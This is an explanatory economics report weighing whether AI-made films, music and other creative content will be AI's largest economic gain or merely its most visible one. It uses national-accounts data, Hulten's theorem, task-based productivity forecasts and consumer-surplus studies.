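# Whether AI-generated entertainment and creative content will be AI's largest economic gains or its most visible ones

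## What counts as a gain, and what counts as creative content

Generative AI is software that produces text, pictures, sound or video on request. It reached a mass public in late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and the songs, images and film clips that people make with such software are now among its most familiar products. There are three views on whether they also bring most of the economic benefit. The first is that entertainment and other creative content will be AI's largest gain, because AI can make, at almost no cost, the things people spend much of their free time on. The second is that creative content is only the most visible gain, and that the largest will come from many small improvements to ordinary tasks across most industries. The third is that most of the gain will come from a few industries outside entertainment, such as software or scientific research.

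A free song and a cheaper invoice can both count as gains, but no single statistic records both. An advertising jingle could be classed as either entertainment or ordinary business. The report therefore has to define "gain" and "creative content" before presenting the evidence.

### General-purpose technologies

The case for diffuse gains relies on the idea of a general-purpose technology. In *General Purpose Technologies*, a 1992 working paper whose journal version appeared in 1995, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued that a handful of these technologies drive whole eras of growth. They gave such a technology three features. First, it is pervasive, meaning that many industries use it as an input, because it performs a generic function such as the rotary motion of a steam engine or electric motor, or the binary logic of a computer chip. Second, it keeps improving, so its price falls or its quality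 rises over a long period. Third, it has "innovational complementarities", meaning that advances in the technology make research and invention more productive in the industries that use it, and their inventions make the technology more worthwhile to improve. Unlike a merely popular product, the electric motor had this third feature. It gave factories cheaper power, but it also let their owners put each machine where the work required it rather than where a belt from the steam engine could reach.

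*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, a spring 2026 review by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, examined whether generative AI has each feature. Estimates of its pervasiveness depend heavily on the sample. The US Census Bureau, which surveys a representative 200,000 firms, found that about 17 per cent used AI in March 2026. The consultancy McKinsey, whose respondents come largely from big corporations, had reported 88 per cent the previous November. The polling firm Gallup found that half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 per cent did so daily. The review lists programming assistants, agents that handle medical paperwork, and software that connects AI models to robots as knock-on inventions. The technology has also improved, with the cost of training a model of a given size halving roughly every eight months through 2024.

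Baily and colleagues call this "suggestive evidence", which seems about right. Improvement is the easiest feature to document. The complementarities are harder because they depend on firms reorganising around the technology, which Baily and colleagues treat as an open question. Use was also still uneven in the data they draw on from Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude. Occupations that hold 87.6 per cent of US jobs accounted for a share of requests to Claude roughly equal to or below their share of employment.

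The label matters because it bears on how long a gain lasts. *Generative AI at the crossroads*, an earlier working paper by the same four economists, contrasts the light bulb with the electric dynamo. The light bulb raised productivity growth while it spread. Once everyone had one, output per hour stayed higher but grew no faster than before. The dynamo kept prompting new inventions, each of which started another round of adoption. If AI did nothing except make songs and pictures cheap, it would probably resemble the light bulb, even if the one-time gain were large. To count as a general-purpose technology, AI would have to lead to further inventions elsewhere, whether through cheap songs and pictures or through something else it does.

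### Four measures of a gain

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If a workshop makes 110 chairs in the time it used to take to make 100, with the same number of workers, its labour productivity has risen by 10 per cent.

A real case shows how much care the measure needs. The output of the US film and sound recording industries, after adjustment for inflation, rose by about 0.9 per cent in 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Chain-Type Quantity Index for Real GDP* (2025). Hours worked in the same industries fell by 7.4 per cent, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours Worked for Information* (2025) records. Put together, the two series imply that output per hour rose by about 9 per cent. It would be tempting to credit AI. But the same sum gives a fall of 7 or 8 per cent in 2021 and a rise of about 12 per cent in 2022, when studios and cinemas were coming back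 from the pandemic. In an industry this small and this volatile, one year's productivity figure says very little about technique. (The calculation also combines two agencies' statistics, so it is a rough one.)

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all inputs combined, and economists use it as a measure of technical progress. Its growth is the growth of output minus the growth of each input, weighted by that input's share of costs. Suppose a workshop makes 10 per cent more chairs by adding 10 per cent more machinery, and machinery makes up 40 per cent of its costs. Its combined inputs grew by 4 per cent, so its TFP grew by only about 6 per cent. The difference between TFP and output per hour worked matters for AI because AI runs on expensive computers. A studio that replaces editors with rented computing raises its output per hour worked even if the rent equals what it saved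 on wages, but in that case its TFP has not changed.

A sector contribution is a sector's productivity growth multiplied by its share of the economy, a calculation based on an accounting theorem. Film and sound recording make up about 0.4 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP), so a 9 per cent rise in their productivity adds about 0.04 of a percentage point to the whole economy's productivity growth. An industry that makes up a tenth of GDP would contribute slightly more if its productivity rose by half a per cent.

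These three measures are all based on output that somebody produces and usually sells. Consumer surplus instead measures the benefit to buyers, which is the most they would have paid for something minus what they did pay. Someone who would have paid $20 for a cinema ticket and gets it for $12 has a surplus of $8.

A gain in consumer surplus may not appear in GDP at all, and vice versa. Suppose a million people each use a free service to make a song, and each would have paid $2 for it. The consumer surplus is $2 million, but their spending, which is what GDP would record, is zero. In contrast, a painter who sells a new portrait for the most the buyer is willing to pay adds the whole price to GDP and leaves the buyer with no surplus.

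A listener who cancels a $10 monthly subscription because free AI music is just as good gains $10 a month in surplus, while measured spending on music falls by the same amount. As long as people still pay something for a good, statisticians can adjust for a fall in its price and count the fall as growth in real output. But they weight each good by what people spend on it, so a free good drops out of the calculation.

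An estimate of consumer surplus will be too high if it ignores what the AI content displaced. An hour spent listening to AI-made songs usually replaces an hour of other music, so the gain is only the extra pleasure over what the listener would otherwise have played. For someone with a large music library, that may be close to nothing. GDP, by contrast, is too low as a guide to well-being when it leaves out free goods.

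### How large the creative sector is

From here on, "the creative sector" means film, television, music, games, publishing and live performance. Ordinary industry statistics group these activities differently. For example, the performing arts series in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2025) came to $190.8 billion in 2024, but that total includes museums and spectator sports.

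For this reason the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, kept a separate arts and cultural account. Its *Arts and Cultural Production Satellite Account, U.S. and States, 2022* (2024) explains that the bureau's statisticians built the account from the relevant parts of their existing data. The account measures value added, which is the pay, profits and net taxes that an industry generates, excluding the materials and services it buys from others. The next edition, *Arts and Cultural Production Satellite Account, U.S. and States, 2023* (2025), put arts and culture at $1.17 trillion in 2023, or 4.2 per cent of GDP. The National Endowment for the Arts' *The U.S. Arts Economy in 2023* (2025) notes that this is more than farming, mining or transport.

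The 4.2 per cent covers much more than most people mean when they predict an AI boom in entertainment. The account's list of industries, *ACPSA Industry Key 2023*, has 35 entries. They include $135 billion of government activity (art classes in public schools, libraries, nature parks), $66 billion of retail trade, $31 billion of architecture and $20 billion of construction, as well as jewellery.

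The bureau also divides the account into "core" industries, worth $265.8 billion, and "supporting" ones, worth $873.8 billion. The core is the wrong measure for this question because film, recorded music, publishing, broadcasting and streaming all count as supporting industries. The core consists of performing arts, museums, design and education, and over half of it is design, which includes advertising, architecture and photography. A better narrow measure would add up only the entries that fit the question.

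| Boundary | Industries included | Value added, 2023 | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Film, video and sound recording | $112 billion | 0.4% |
| Creative sector | The above, plus broadcasting, publishing, web publishing and streaming, performing companies, event promoters, and independent artists, writers and performers | $657 billion | 2.4% |
| Wide | All 35 industries in the arts and cultural account | $1,170 billion | 4.2% |

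The middle row is the least certain, because its largest entry, web publishing and streaming ($182 billion), covers many kinds of internet publishing as well as streamed films and music. Without that entry, the share drops to about 1.7 per cent. Games have no separate entry and presumably fall under arts-related software, which the account groups with publishing. The whole US information sector, which includes telephone companies, business software and most of the media, provides a different kind of upper limit. It was 5.6 per cent of GDP at the end of 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Value Added by Industry* (2026).

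Nobody can update the wide figure, because on 10 February 2026 the Bureau of Economic Analysis marked its arts and cultural account "No longer regularly produced" (*Discontinued or Delayed Statistics*). The official series therefore ends in 2023, barely a year after ChatGPT came out, just when it would have become useful for measuring AI's effect on the arts. The bureau had already dropped its digital economy account in 2024, and *Why Did the US Stop Tracking Its Trillion-Dollar Creative Economy?* (Córdova, 2026) notes that regional substitutes have been disappearing as well. The narrow series, which covers film and sound recording, continues. Those industries produced $119.4 billion of value added in 2024, up from $113.9 billion in 2023 (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *Gross Domestic Product*, 2025).

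The arts can be valuable even if their share of GDP is small. Rushton (2026), in *Culture's share of Gross Domestic Product does not matter for arts advocacy*, illustrates this with farming. The arts make up a larger share of GDP than agriculture, which Rushton calls "a civilizational success story about agriculture" because farmers became so productive that food now takes up little of the economy. Rushton is criticizing the use of these figures in arguments over public funding, but the reasoning also applies to AI. If AI made films and songs much cheaper, as farm machinery did with grain, the creative sector's share of GDP might well shrink, and its audiences could still be much better off. The sector's share of GDP limits how much it can add to measured productivity in the near term, but not how much it can add to consumer surplus.

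### Creative work that other firms use

The boundary has another weakness, which affects how to read almost any figure on AI and creativity. Much of the creative content that people make with AI, such as advertisements, product photographs, slides, website text and training videos, never reaches an audience that wants it for its own sake. It looks creative, but economically it is an input that a firm uses up in selling shoes or insurance.

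Suppose a shoe company pays an agency $5 million a year for pictures and slogans, then starts making them itself with AI tools that cost $500,000. The shoe company's value added rises by $4.5 million because it buys less from other companies. The agency's value added falls by up to $5 million, and the AI supplier's rises by up to $500,000. At first, GDP barely changes. It grows when the agency's staff move to other useful work, and the eventual gain is about $4.5 million a year if that work is worth as much as their old work. In the statistics, the shoe industry becomes more productive and advertising shrinks, so figures for the creative industries alone would show a decline.

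The official account addresses this only in part. It counts 42.8 per cent of what advertising agencies produce as arts and culture, so even a specialist agency's output is only partly included. Creative goods and services from firms outside the arts have a single residual entry of $30 billion, less than 3 per cent of the total, and the industry key's example is a sawmill that makes custom woodwork. A bank employee's slides are counted as part of the cost of banking, not as a cultural product.

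Gains are best classified by who buys the content, not by what it looks like. A song that someone plays for pleasure belongs to the creative sector, but the same song in a car advertisement belongs with the diffuse gains, as do product pictures and slides. Conversely, a film studio that uses AI to check its contracts makes the creative sector more productive without making any creative content.

Data on AI use seldom reflect this distinction. In the Anthropic figures that Baily and colleagues reproduce, arts, design, entertainment and media are among the occupations with far more requests to Claude than their share of jobs would predict. This may not be evidence of a boom in creative work, because the researchers who compiled the figures sorted conversations by task, not by the user's employer. A plumber's request for a catchy line for the side of a van would count towards the creative occupations.

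## The view that creative gains are the most visible and everyday uses the largest

Those who expect diffuse gains think most of AI's economic benefit will come from everyday uses, such as writing a plumber's slogan, preparing a quotation faster, or finishing a report in a morning instead of a day. They think films and songs get the attention but come from a sector too small to produce most of the gain.

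Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who won the Nobel prize in 2024, comes close to holding both halves of the view. In his Fortune essay *MIT economist markets overestimated AI driven productivity gains* (2024), he wrote that AI could help doctors with diagnosis, but only if models became far more reliable than "gimmicks" that can write Shakespearean sonnets. He estimates AI's economic gain from cost savings on tasks across the economy, although he expects even those savings to be modest. Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and at the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, have made larger forecasts in much the same way.

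### Why people notice creative uses

Consumers encounter AI songs and pictures directly. When an insurer uses AI to process claims more cheaply, its customers see a slightly lower premium at most, and they cannot tell why it fell. A clerk whose work takes 5 per cent less time saves 24 minutes in an eight-hour day, which even the clerk might not notice.

A picture or a film clip is also easy to share, and the recipient needs no training to judge it. People rarely share routine office work such as a reconciled ledger. The creative professions under threat are better known to the public than accounting is. Hollywood's writers and actors both went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and famous actors could make the case on camera.

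These are reasons to expect a gap between attention and economic weight, but neither they nor the forecasts below measure it. A proper test would count news stories about AI by type of use and compare each type's share of the coverage with its share of the economic gain. Surveys only hint at where people encounter AI. Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* cites survey figures from Bick and colleagues showing that, in the second half of 2024, 33.7 per cent of American adults used generative AI outside work and 26.4 per cent of workers used it at work. The figure for use outside work includes recipes and homework as well as songs.

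A visible gain could also be a large one, so the claim that creative gains are small needs a separate argument. That argument comes from a theorem about how productivity gains add up.

### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved the theorem that lies behind sector contributions. For small changes, they add up to the productivity gain of the whole economy:

g = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

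Here g is the growth of the economy's TFP, a₁ is the productivity growth of the first industry and w₁ is its weight. If productivity means value added per unit of labour and capital, the weight is the industry's share of GDP. Hulten also counted purchased materials as inputs, so in his version the weight is the industry's sales divided by GDP.

Both versions give the same answer. Suppose steelmakers sell $200 of steel in an economy with a GDP of $1,000, and spend half of that $200 on ore and power. If they learn to make the same steel with 1 per cent less of everything, they free $2 of resources for other uses, so GDP can rise by 0.2 per cent. The $2 is a 1 per cent gain relative to their sales, which have a weight of 20 per cent of GDP, or a 2 per cent gain relative to their $100 of value added, which has a weight of 10 per cent.

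The formula leaves out who buys the steel and where steelworkers go afterwards because, in a competitive economy, prices already reflect what each good is worth at the margin. Moving a few workers between industries would not change the value of total output, so only the saving itself counts. This reasoning does not hold if monopolies or taxes distort prices, or if the change is large.

The case for diffuse gains comes mostly from applying this formula. A sector that makes up 1 per cent of GDP and becomes 50 per cent more productive adds 0.5 per cent to the economy's output. Work that makes up 30 per cent of GDP and becomes 5 per cent more productive adds 1.5 per cent. To match that, the small sector would have to become 150 per cent more productive, making two and a half times as much with the same inputs.

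At these industries' actual sizes, the required productivity gain is lower for the creative sector as a whole but higher for film and music. The creative sector, at about 2.4 per cent of US GDP, would need to become about 63 per cent more productive to add the same 1.5 per cent. Film, video and sound recording, at 0.4 per cent, would need a gain of 375 per cent. Someone who holds this view can therefore accept that AI will transform film-making and still expect most of the gain in measured output to come from elsewhere.

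### Acemoglu's calculation

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), first circulated in April 2024, applies a version of the theorem to tasks instead of industries. In its model, AI makes some tasks cheaper, and TFP rises by those tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the average cost saving on them. The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, lists the four numbers the calculation needs.

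The first number is exposure, the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI could do almost entirely. Acemoglu put it at about 20 per cent, using ratings by Eloundou and colleagues of how much of each task in a database of occupations AI could do. The second number is the share of those tasks worth automating, 23 per cent, because AI would cost more than it saved on the rest. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 per cent of GDP.

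The third number is the saving in labour costs where firms use AI. Acemoglu's figure is 27 per cent, midway between a 14 per cent gain in a study of customer service and a 40 per cent gain in a study of professional writing. Labour makes up only 53.5 per cent of the cost of the exposed tasks, so the overall saving on them is about 14.4 per cent. Multiplying 4.6 per cent of GDP by 14.4 per cent gives a total gain of 0.66 per cent over ten years, or less than 0.07 of a percentage point a year.

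Two other versions of this figure circulate. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), the working paper of April 2024 gave 0.71 per cent, which Acemoglu lowered to about 0.55 per cent because some tasks are harder for AI to learn than those in the early experiments. His estimate was still 0.55 per cent in June 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (2026).

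Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 per cent is small enough to weaken the argument from size. The creative sector could match all of it by becoming 27.5 per cent more productive over a decade, which does not seem far-fetched for an industry whose basic tools are changing. Everyday uses are clearly the largest gain only if they are fairly large in total as well as widely spread.

### Later forecasts

Most later forecasts are larger, and many keep Acemoglu's formula but change the inputs. Arnon, writing for the Penn Wharton Budget Model in September 2025, counted every task of which AI could do at least half, which doubled the exposed share to 40 per cent. Arnon kept the 23 per cent filter and assumed that savings in labour costs would start at 25 per cent and rise to 40 per cent over the coming decades. He also based the timing of adoption on how quickly workplaces took up earlier technologies such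 as the personal computer. On these assumptions, AI's contribution peaks in the early 2030s, at about 0.2 of a percentage point a year.

The MIT Stone Center compares Acemoglu's inputs with those of Aghion and Bunel (2024), who assumed that AI could affect tasks worth 60 per cent of GDP, that half of these would be worth automating, and that the average saving would be 40 per cent. None of these differences from Acemoglu's inputs is outlandish by itself, but multiplied together they make the result about ten times as large.

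*Miracle or Myth*, by the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief, uses a sector-by-sector model that also tracks what industries buy from one another. A follow-up by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, multiplies an average gain of 30 per cent by each sector's exposure to AI and by the share of firms likely to use AI in their core business by 2034. In its estimates, AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, which have large finance and professional services industries, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan, which rely more on manufacturing.

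*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, sets out three scenarios to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. AI takes on 4 per cent of tasks in the modest scenario, 12 per cent in the substantial one and nearly a third in the extreme one (Axios, *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). GDP ends up 1.6, 8.3 and 32 per cent higher, respectively, than it would have been without AI. These GDP gains exceed the TFP gains in the table below largely because AI also draws in more capital.

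| Forecast | What it measures | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | 0.66% over ten years |
| Arnon (Penn Wharton) | TFP | 1.5% by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 |
| Filippucci and colleagues (OECD, first study) | TFP | 0.25 to 0.6 points a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP | 6.8% over ten years |
| Filippucci and colleagues (OECD, G7 study), US and Britain | Labour productivity | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year |
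| Korinek and colleagues | TFP | 0.7%, 3.1% or 13.4% over six years |

Korinek and colleagues class the Penn Wharton forecast with their substantial scenario, but its figure of 1.5 per cent by 2035 is much closer to their modest one. The creative sector would need a productivity gain of about 63 per cent to match that figure on its own, and it would have to become almost four times as productive to match Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 per cent.

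All these figures describe measured output. Korinek and colleagues say they do not put a value on what AI does for households outside the market.

### Inputs that are out of date

Acemoglu's 27 per cent is probably the most outdated figure, because both studies behind it tested early tools. Merali (2025) ran a larger experiment with newer ones, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own fields, such as assessing a supplier's contract, either unaided or with one of 13 AI models. They were paid $15 a task, or $30 if expert graders rated the work highly. People with AI earned 81 per cent more per minute before bonuses, and their work got better grades. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about another 8 per cent.

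Merali then put these results into Acemoglu's formula. By the middle of the coming decade, workers on exposed tasks would be 175 per cent more productive than people working unaided. Merali also dropped the 23 per cent filter, arguing that running AI costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wages. The formula then gave a gain of about 20 per cent over ten years.

That is probably too high, even if every input is right. Someone who does 2.75 times as much in an hour saves 64 per cent of the labour cost of a task, not 175 per cent. With 64 per cent in the formula, the result is about 7 per cent, which is still ten times Acemoglu's. (Acemoglu's 27 per cent blurs the same distinction, but it matters much less at that size.)

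Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* used Claude to estimate how long the tasks in users' conversations with it would have taken without AI, and forecast gains of 1.8 percentage points a year. *AI Economics* (2026), which compares this method with Acemoglu's, notes that the forecast drops to between 0.7 and 1.2 points after adjustments for tasks at which Claude fails and for new bottlenecks elsewhere. The adjusted range overlaps with the OECD's, although an AI model's estimate of the time it has saved should be treated with some caution.

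The exposure ratings are also old, since they describe the language models of 2023 and, in the OECD's broader measure, software built on those models. The raters had not seen AI agents that carry out long jobs by themselves, so 20 per cent is very likely too low now. According to a later revision of *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Acemoglu acknowledged in October 2026 that such agents had arrived faster than he anticipated. The 23 per cent filter is a poor fit because it comes from research by Svanberg and colleagues on computer vision, where a firm may have to pay for its own system. A subscription to a general-purpose chatbot is a much smaller commitment.

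Slow adoption is the part of Acemoglu's case that has held up best. He said in the same interview that firms were still slow to use AI in production, and the Census Bureau's figure of about 17 per cent of US firms using AI in March 2026 is consistent with that. Merali found a related problem within the experiment. On analytical tasks, the best models working alone scored above 6 out of 7. People who used those models made the output worse by editing it, and their work scored about 4.35, no better than the work of people with much weaker models.

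Updating these inputs raises the total gain, but it raises the creative sector's share only if AI has improved more at creative work than at other work.

### Exposure by occupation

Arnon gives the share of tasks that AI could automate in 22 groups of occupations. These are some of them:

| Occupation group | Tasks exposed to AI |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 75.5% |
| Business and financial operations | 68.4% |
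| Computing and mathematics | 62.6% |
| Sales | 60.1% |
| Management | 49.9% |
| Legal | 47.5% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 45.8% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 23.1% |
| Construction and extraction | 8.9% |

The arts group ranks seventh, only slightly above the 40 per cent average for all labour income. Office support is far more exposed and employs several times as many people. It is also near the top of a separate ranking in the Atlanta Fed's *Research spotlight two* (2026), along with computing, law, management and business.

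But occupational figures, like the data on requests to Claude, don't show who the employer is. The arts group includes designers who work for banks, but not a film studio's accountants. If we sort by industry instead, creative firms look more exposed. In the OECD's study of the G7, Filippucci and colleagues place publishing and media among the five most exposed sectors, with 50 to 80 per cent of their tasks affected. The other four are finance, professional services, telecoms, and information technology services.

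The argument for everyday uses therefore rests on the size of the sectors involved, not on creative work being hard to automate. If AI could help with 80 per cent of the creative sector's tasks, 60 per cent of firms adopted it, and it made each of those tasks 30 per cent more productive (the top of the OECD's ranges), the sector's productivity would rise by 14.4 per cent. That would add about 0.35 per cent to GDP. The five most exposed sectors make up about a quarter of the US economy, so the same improvement there would add 3.6 per cent. For creative firms to contribute as much, AI would have to raise their productivity about ten times as much as it raised productivity in those five sectors.

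### When the changes are large

A tenfold advantage is conceivable for a technology that can produce a picture in seconds. The main objection to using Hulten's theorem here is that it does not hold for changes that large. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extends the theorem to large changes. For such changes, the effect also depends on how industries supply one another and how easily buyers can replace one good with another.

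Oil is the classic case. Marginal Revolution's *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017) points out that oil prices rose sharply before almost all US recessions, although the oil industry looks too small to matter that much. When Baqaee and Farhi allowed for large changes, their estimate of the damage from the 1970s oil shocks almost tripled.

The oil shocks of the 1970s are not a good precedent for expecting a boom in entertainment to be worth more than the sector's size suggests. The shocks cut the supply of something other industries could not do without, whereas few industries need entertainment to keep running. Doubling the supply of an essential input also helps much less than halving it hurts, because something else soon becomes the bottleneck.

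A large gain depends most on the elasticity of substitution, which describes how strongly buyers shift towards a good when its relative price falls. If the elasticity is above 1, the good's share of spending rises as its relative price falls. The table below shows the contribution of the same sector with 1 per cent of GDP, calculated with a standard constant-elasticity formula of the type that Korinek and colleagues use for tasks.

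| Elasticity of substitution | Gain to the economy if the sector becomes 50% more productive | Gain if it becomes ten times as productive | Productivity needed to add 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37% | 1.4% | 15 times today's |
| 1 | 0.41% | 2.3% | 4.4 times |
| 2 | 0.50% | 9% | 2.5 times |

The earlier example, in which the small sector needed a gain of 150 per cent, matches the bottom row, which is the most favourable to the sector. Merali's 20 per cent also requires an elasticity of about 2. The diffuse gain hardly depends on the elasticity. A 5 per cent improvement in work that makes up 30 per cent of GDP adds between 1.46 and 1.5 per cent in all three cases, because no single task changes much. Hulten's theorem therefore works well for everyday gains but poorly for a very large change in a single industry.

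Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, though they note that some estimates are above 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a lower value and model production as a chain of weak links, in which the slowest task limits total output. According to Balsinde's (2026) summary, infinite productivity in today's software tasks would raise GDP in that model by only about 2 per cent, which is roughly software's share of the economy. By the same logic, free and unlimited films and recordings would add about 0.4 per cent to GDP, and free and unlimited output from the whole creative sector would add about 2.4 per cent.

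Weak links are the best theoretical argument that spread matters, because when they limit output, a large gain requires improvement in many tasks at once. They also imply that the gain will take a long time. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Jones expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but to add only modestly to growth in the medium term.

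There is some historical support for this. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that cumulative US TFP growth between 1948 and 2014 was 20 percentage points lower because slowly improving industries grew as a share of the economy's sales. The industries that improved fastest became cheap, so their further progress added less to overall growth. If entertainment has a low elasticity, AI would shrink its share in the same way. If the elasticity is above 1, entertainment's share would grow as it got cheaper, and today's 2.4 per cent would no longer limit what it could add. Motion pictures made entertainment far cheaper, and their history provides some evidence about which outcome is more likely.

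## The view that entertainment could bring the largest gains to consumers

The creative sector's small size limits how much it can add to measured output, but not how much people enjoy what it makes. Someone who expects entertainment to be AI's largest gain can therefore accept the calculations that favour everyday uses and still object that they measure the wrong thing. On this view, AI's effect on people's free time matters most, and much of that benefit involves no payment.

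No economist seems to have made this case in full. Several have made parts of it, though none of them says that entertainment will be AI's largest gain. Tyler Cowen, co-author of the economics blog Marginal Revolution, has argued that many of AI's gains will come from new goods, and mentions AI songs and pictures among the things people enjoy. Brad DeLong, an economic historian at Berkeley, valued home entertainment by the hours people spend on it. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon have measured what free digital goods, including AI chatbots, are worth to their users.

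### From cheap first copies to unmeasured value

A recording is a non-rival good, meaning one person can play it without leaving less for anyone else. Almost all its cost comes from making the first copy. A $100 million film costs $2 per viewer if 50 million people watch it and $2,000 per viewer if only 50,000 do, which is why nobody makes such films for small audiences.

AI lowers the cost of making the first copy. Suppose 20,000 people would each pay $5 for a drama series about medieval shipbuilders. Their $100,000 would fall far short of the cost of a conventional production. If AI tools cut the cost to $30,000, the series would be worth making, and the total gain would be $70,000. A great many tastes may be too rare for a studio to serve.

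The gain in this example comes from a new good, and forecasts based on cost savings leave out such gains. Cowen made this objection in a 2024 review of Acemoglu's paper. A good that nobody makes is like a good with an infinite price, so its arrival can be worth much more than a small saving on something people already buy. Cowen's example was Character.ai, a service for talking to fictional characters. He added that the gain depends on how easily people could have used an old good instead. This qualification matters a great deal for films and songs.

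The case also relies on entertainment taking up a much larger share of people's time than of the economy. Someone who watches three hours of screen entertainment a day spends almost a fifth of their waking life on it, while the whole creative sector makes up about 2.4 per cent of US GDP. The gap is widest for people on low incomes. According to Virginia Postrel's *Who Needs a Raise When You Have TV*, among Americans with one full-time job in 2012, the lowest-paid quarter watched 2 hours and 36 minutes of television a day, 41 minutes more than the best-paid quarter.

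Finally, GDP misses most, but not all, of the value of free goods. Marginal Revolution's *Consumer surplus from the internet, revisited* (2011) points out that GDP includes the smartphones people buy to go online and the work they do in jobs they found there. A free AI song similarly adds to GDP through sales of headphones and advertising, but those sales would be a poor measure of how much people liked the song.

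### Valuing entertainment by the hours people spend on it

A streaming subscriber pays nothing extra to watch for another hour. Coyle and Nakamura explain in *Time Use and Household-Centric Measurement of Welfare in the Digital Economy* (2021) that the subscriber gives up the hour itself, so the value of that time is what matters. Economists can use this approach to value free goods, as Goolsbee and Klenow did for the internet in 2006. Internet access then accounted for about 0.2 per cent of American consumers' spending, but people spent around a tenth of their leisure time online.

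To estimate how much people would lose if the internet vanished, Goolsbee and Klenow needed something like a price that varied from person to person, and they used wages. Going online takes a lot of time and very little money compared with, say, eating out, so it is relatively more expensive for someone whose time is worth $50 an hour than for someone whose time is worth $10. If high earners spend much less of their free time online than low earners, other pleasures must be good substitutes for the internet. The smaller the difference, the worse the substitutes must be and the more people would lose without the internet.

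In a standard model with a constant elasticity of substitution, the gain from having a good at all is:

gain = (1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1)) − 1

Here s is the good's share of "full income", which counts the value of people's time as well as their money, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the good and everything else. If s is 3 per cent and σ is 2, the gain is about 3 per cent of full income. If σ is 4, meaning the good has closer substitutes, the gain is only about 1 per cent. Goolsbee and Klenow's estimate for the internet was about 2 per cent, or several thousand dollars per user, roughly ten times what spending alone would suggest. According to Equitable Growth's *How much is the Internet worth to the average American?*, the economist Noah Smith thought this was probably a lower limit by the mid-2010s, because many more people were online by then.

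Hours online did grow quickly. Brynjolfsson and Oh, in *The Attention Economy*, report that by 2011 Americans spent 13.8 hours a week on the internet at home, or 12 per cent of their waking time. (Economic historians have valued early cinema by the hours people spent watching it, too.)

DeLong's calculation, drafted in November 2014 (Equitable Growth, *Over at Project Syndicate*), is the closest anyone came before generative AI to arguing that entertainment could bring consumers the largest gains. Spending on telecoms, computing and audio-visual entertainment made up 2 per cent of the economy. If prices in that category fell by 10 per cent a year, consumers' living standards would rise by 0.2 per cent a year. But people in rich countries spent about two hours a day with audio-visual devices, a fifth of their free waking time. DeLong supposed that broadband had doubled the pleasure they got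 from those hours, which the version published by the World Economic Forum (2014) compares to having two extra hours. That would raise living standards by 0.6 per cent a year, three times the gain from falling prices.

DeLong called the doubling a guess and doubted that it settled the matter. It assumes that Netflix and Facebook are far better than the ways people used to pass an evening. He also suspected that people enjoy having more partly because it means having more than their neighbours. If so, ordinary growth figures already overstate how much better off people feel. He tentatively concluded that the unmeasured gains from information technology only offset this overstatement.

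Cowen has a different objection to time-based estimates. People stop browsing when another hour online would be worth less to them than an hour of something else, so the last hour online cannot be worth much more than the alternative. This is right about the last hour, but consumer surplus comes mostly from the earlier ones, such as the hour someone spends watching a programme they had looked forward to all week. The objection is stronger against AI entertainment than it was against the internet, because most viewers already have more to watch than they have time for. If AI mainly adds to what is available, it may improve only the hours that were worth least.

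### Paying people to give things up

The other method is to ask people how much money they would accept to go without a good. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) offered each participant a choice between keeping a service and giving it up for a set period for a sum of money. Different people were offered different sums, so the share who kept the service at each price gives a demand curve. Some of the choices were hypothetical, but in others participants received real money if they went without the service. The median Facebook user wanted about $48 to give up the site for a month.

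Later experiments used the same design on a larger scale. In one, which included nearly 40,000 Facebook users in 13 countries, fewer than a fifth would have given up Facebook for a month for $5, and more than three-quarters would have done so for $100 (Savchuk, 2024).

The 2019 study also valued whole categories of online service. These are the medians, as the news site Pulse Live Kenya lists them:

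| Online service | What the median person would want for giving it up for a year |
|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 |
| Email | $8,414 |
| Maps | $3,648 |
| Video | $1,173 |
| Online shopping | $842 |
| Social media | $322 |
| Music | $168 |
| Messaging | $155 |

This table weakens the case that entertainment brings consumers the largest gains. It measures value to users, so the small amount that people spend on video and music does not lower their figures. Even so, the two together come to $1,341, about a thirteenth of the figure for search engines. People seem to put the highest value on tools for finding things out and getting things done.

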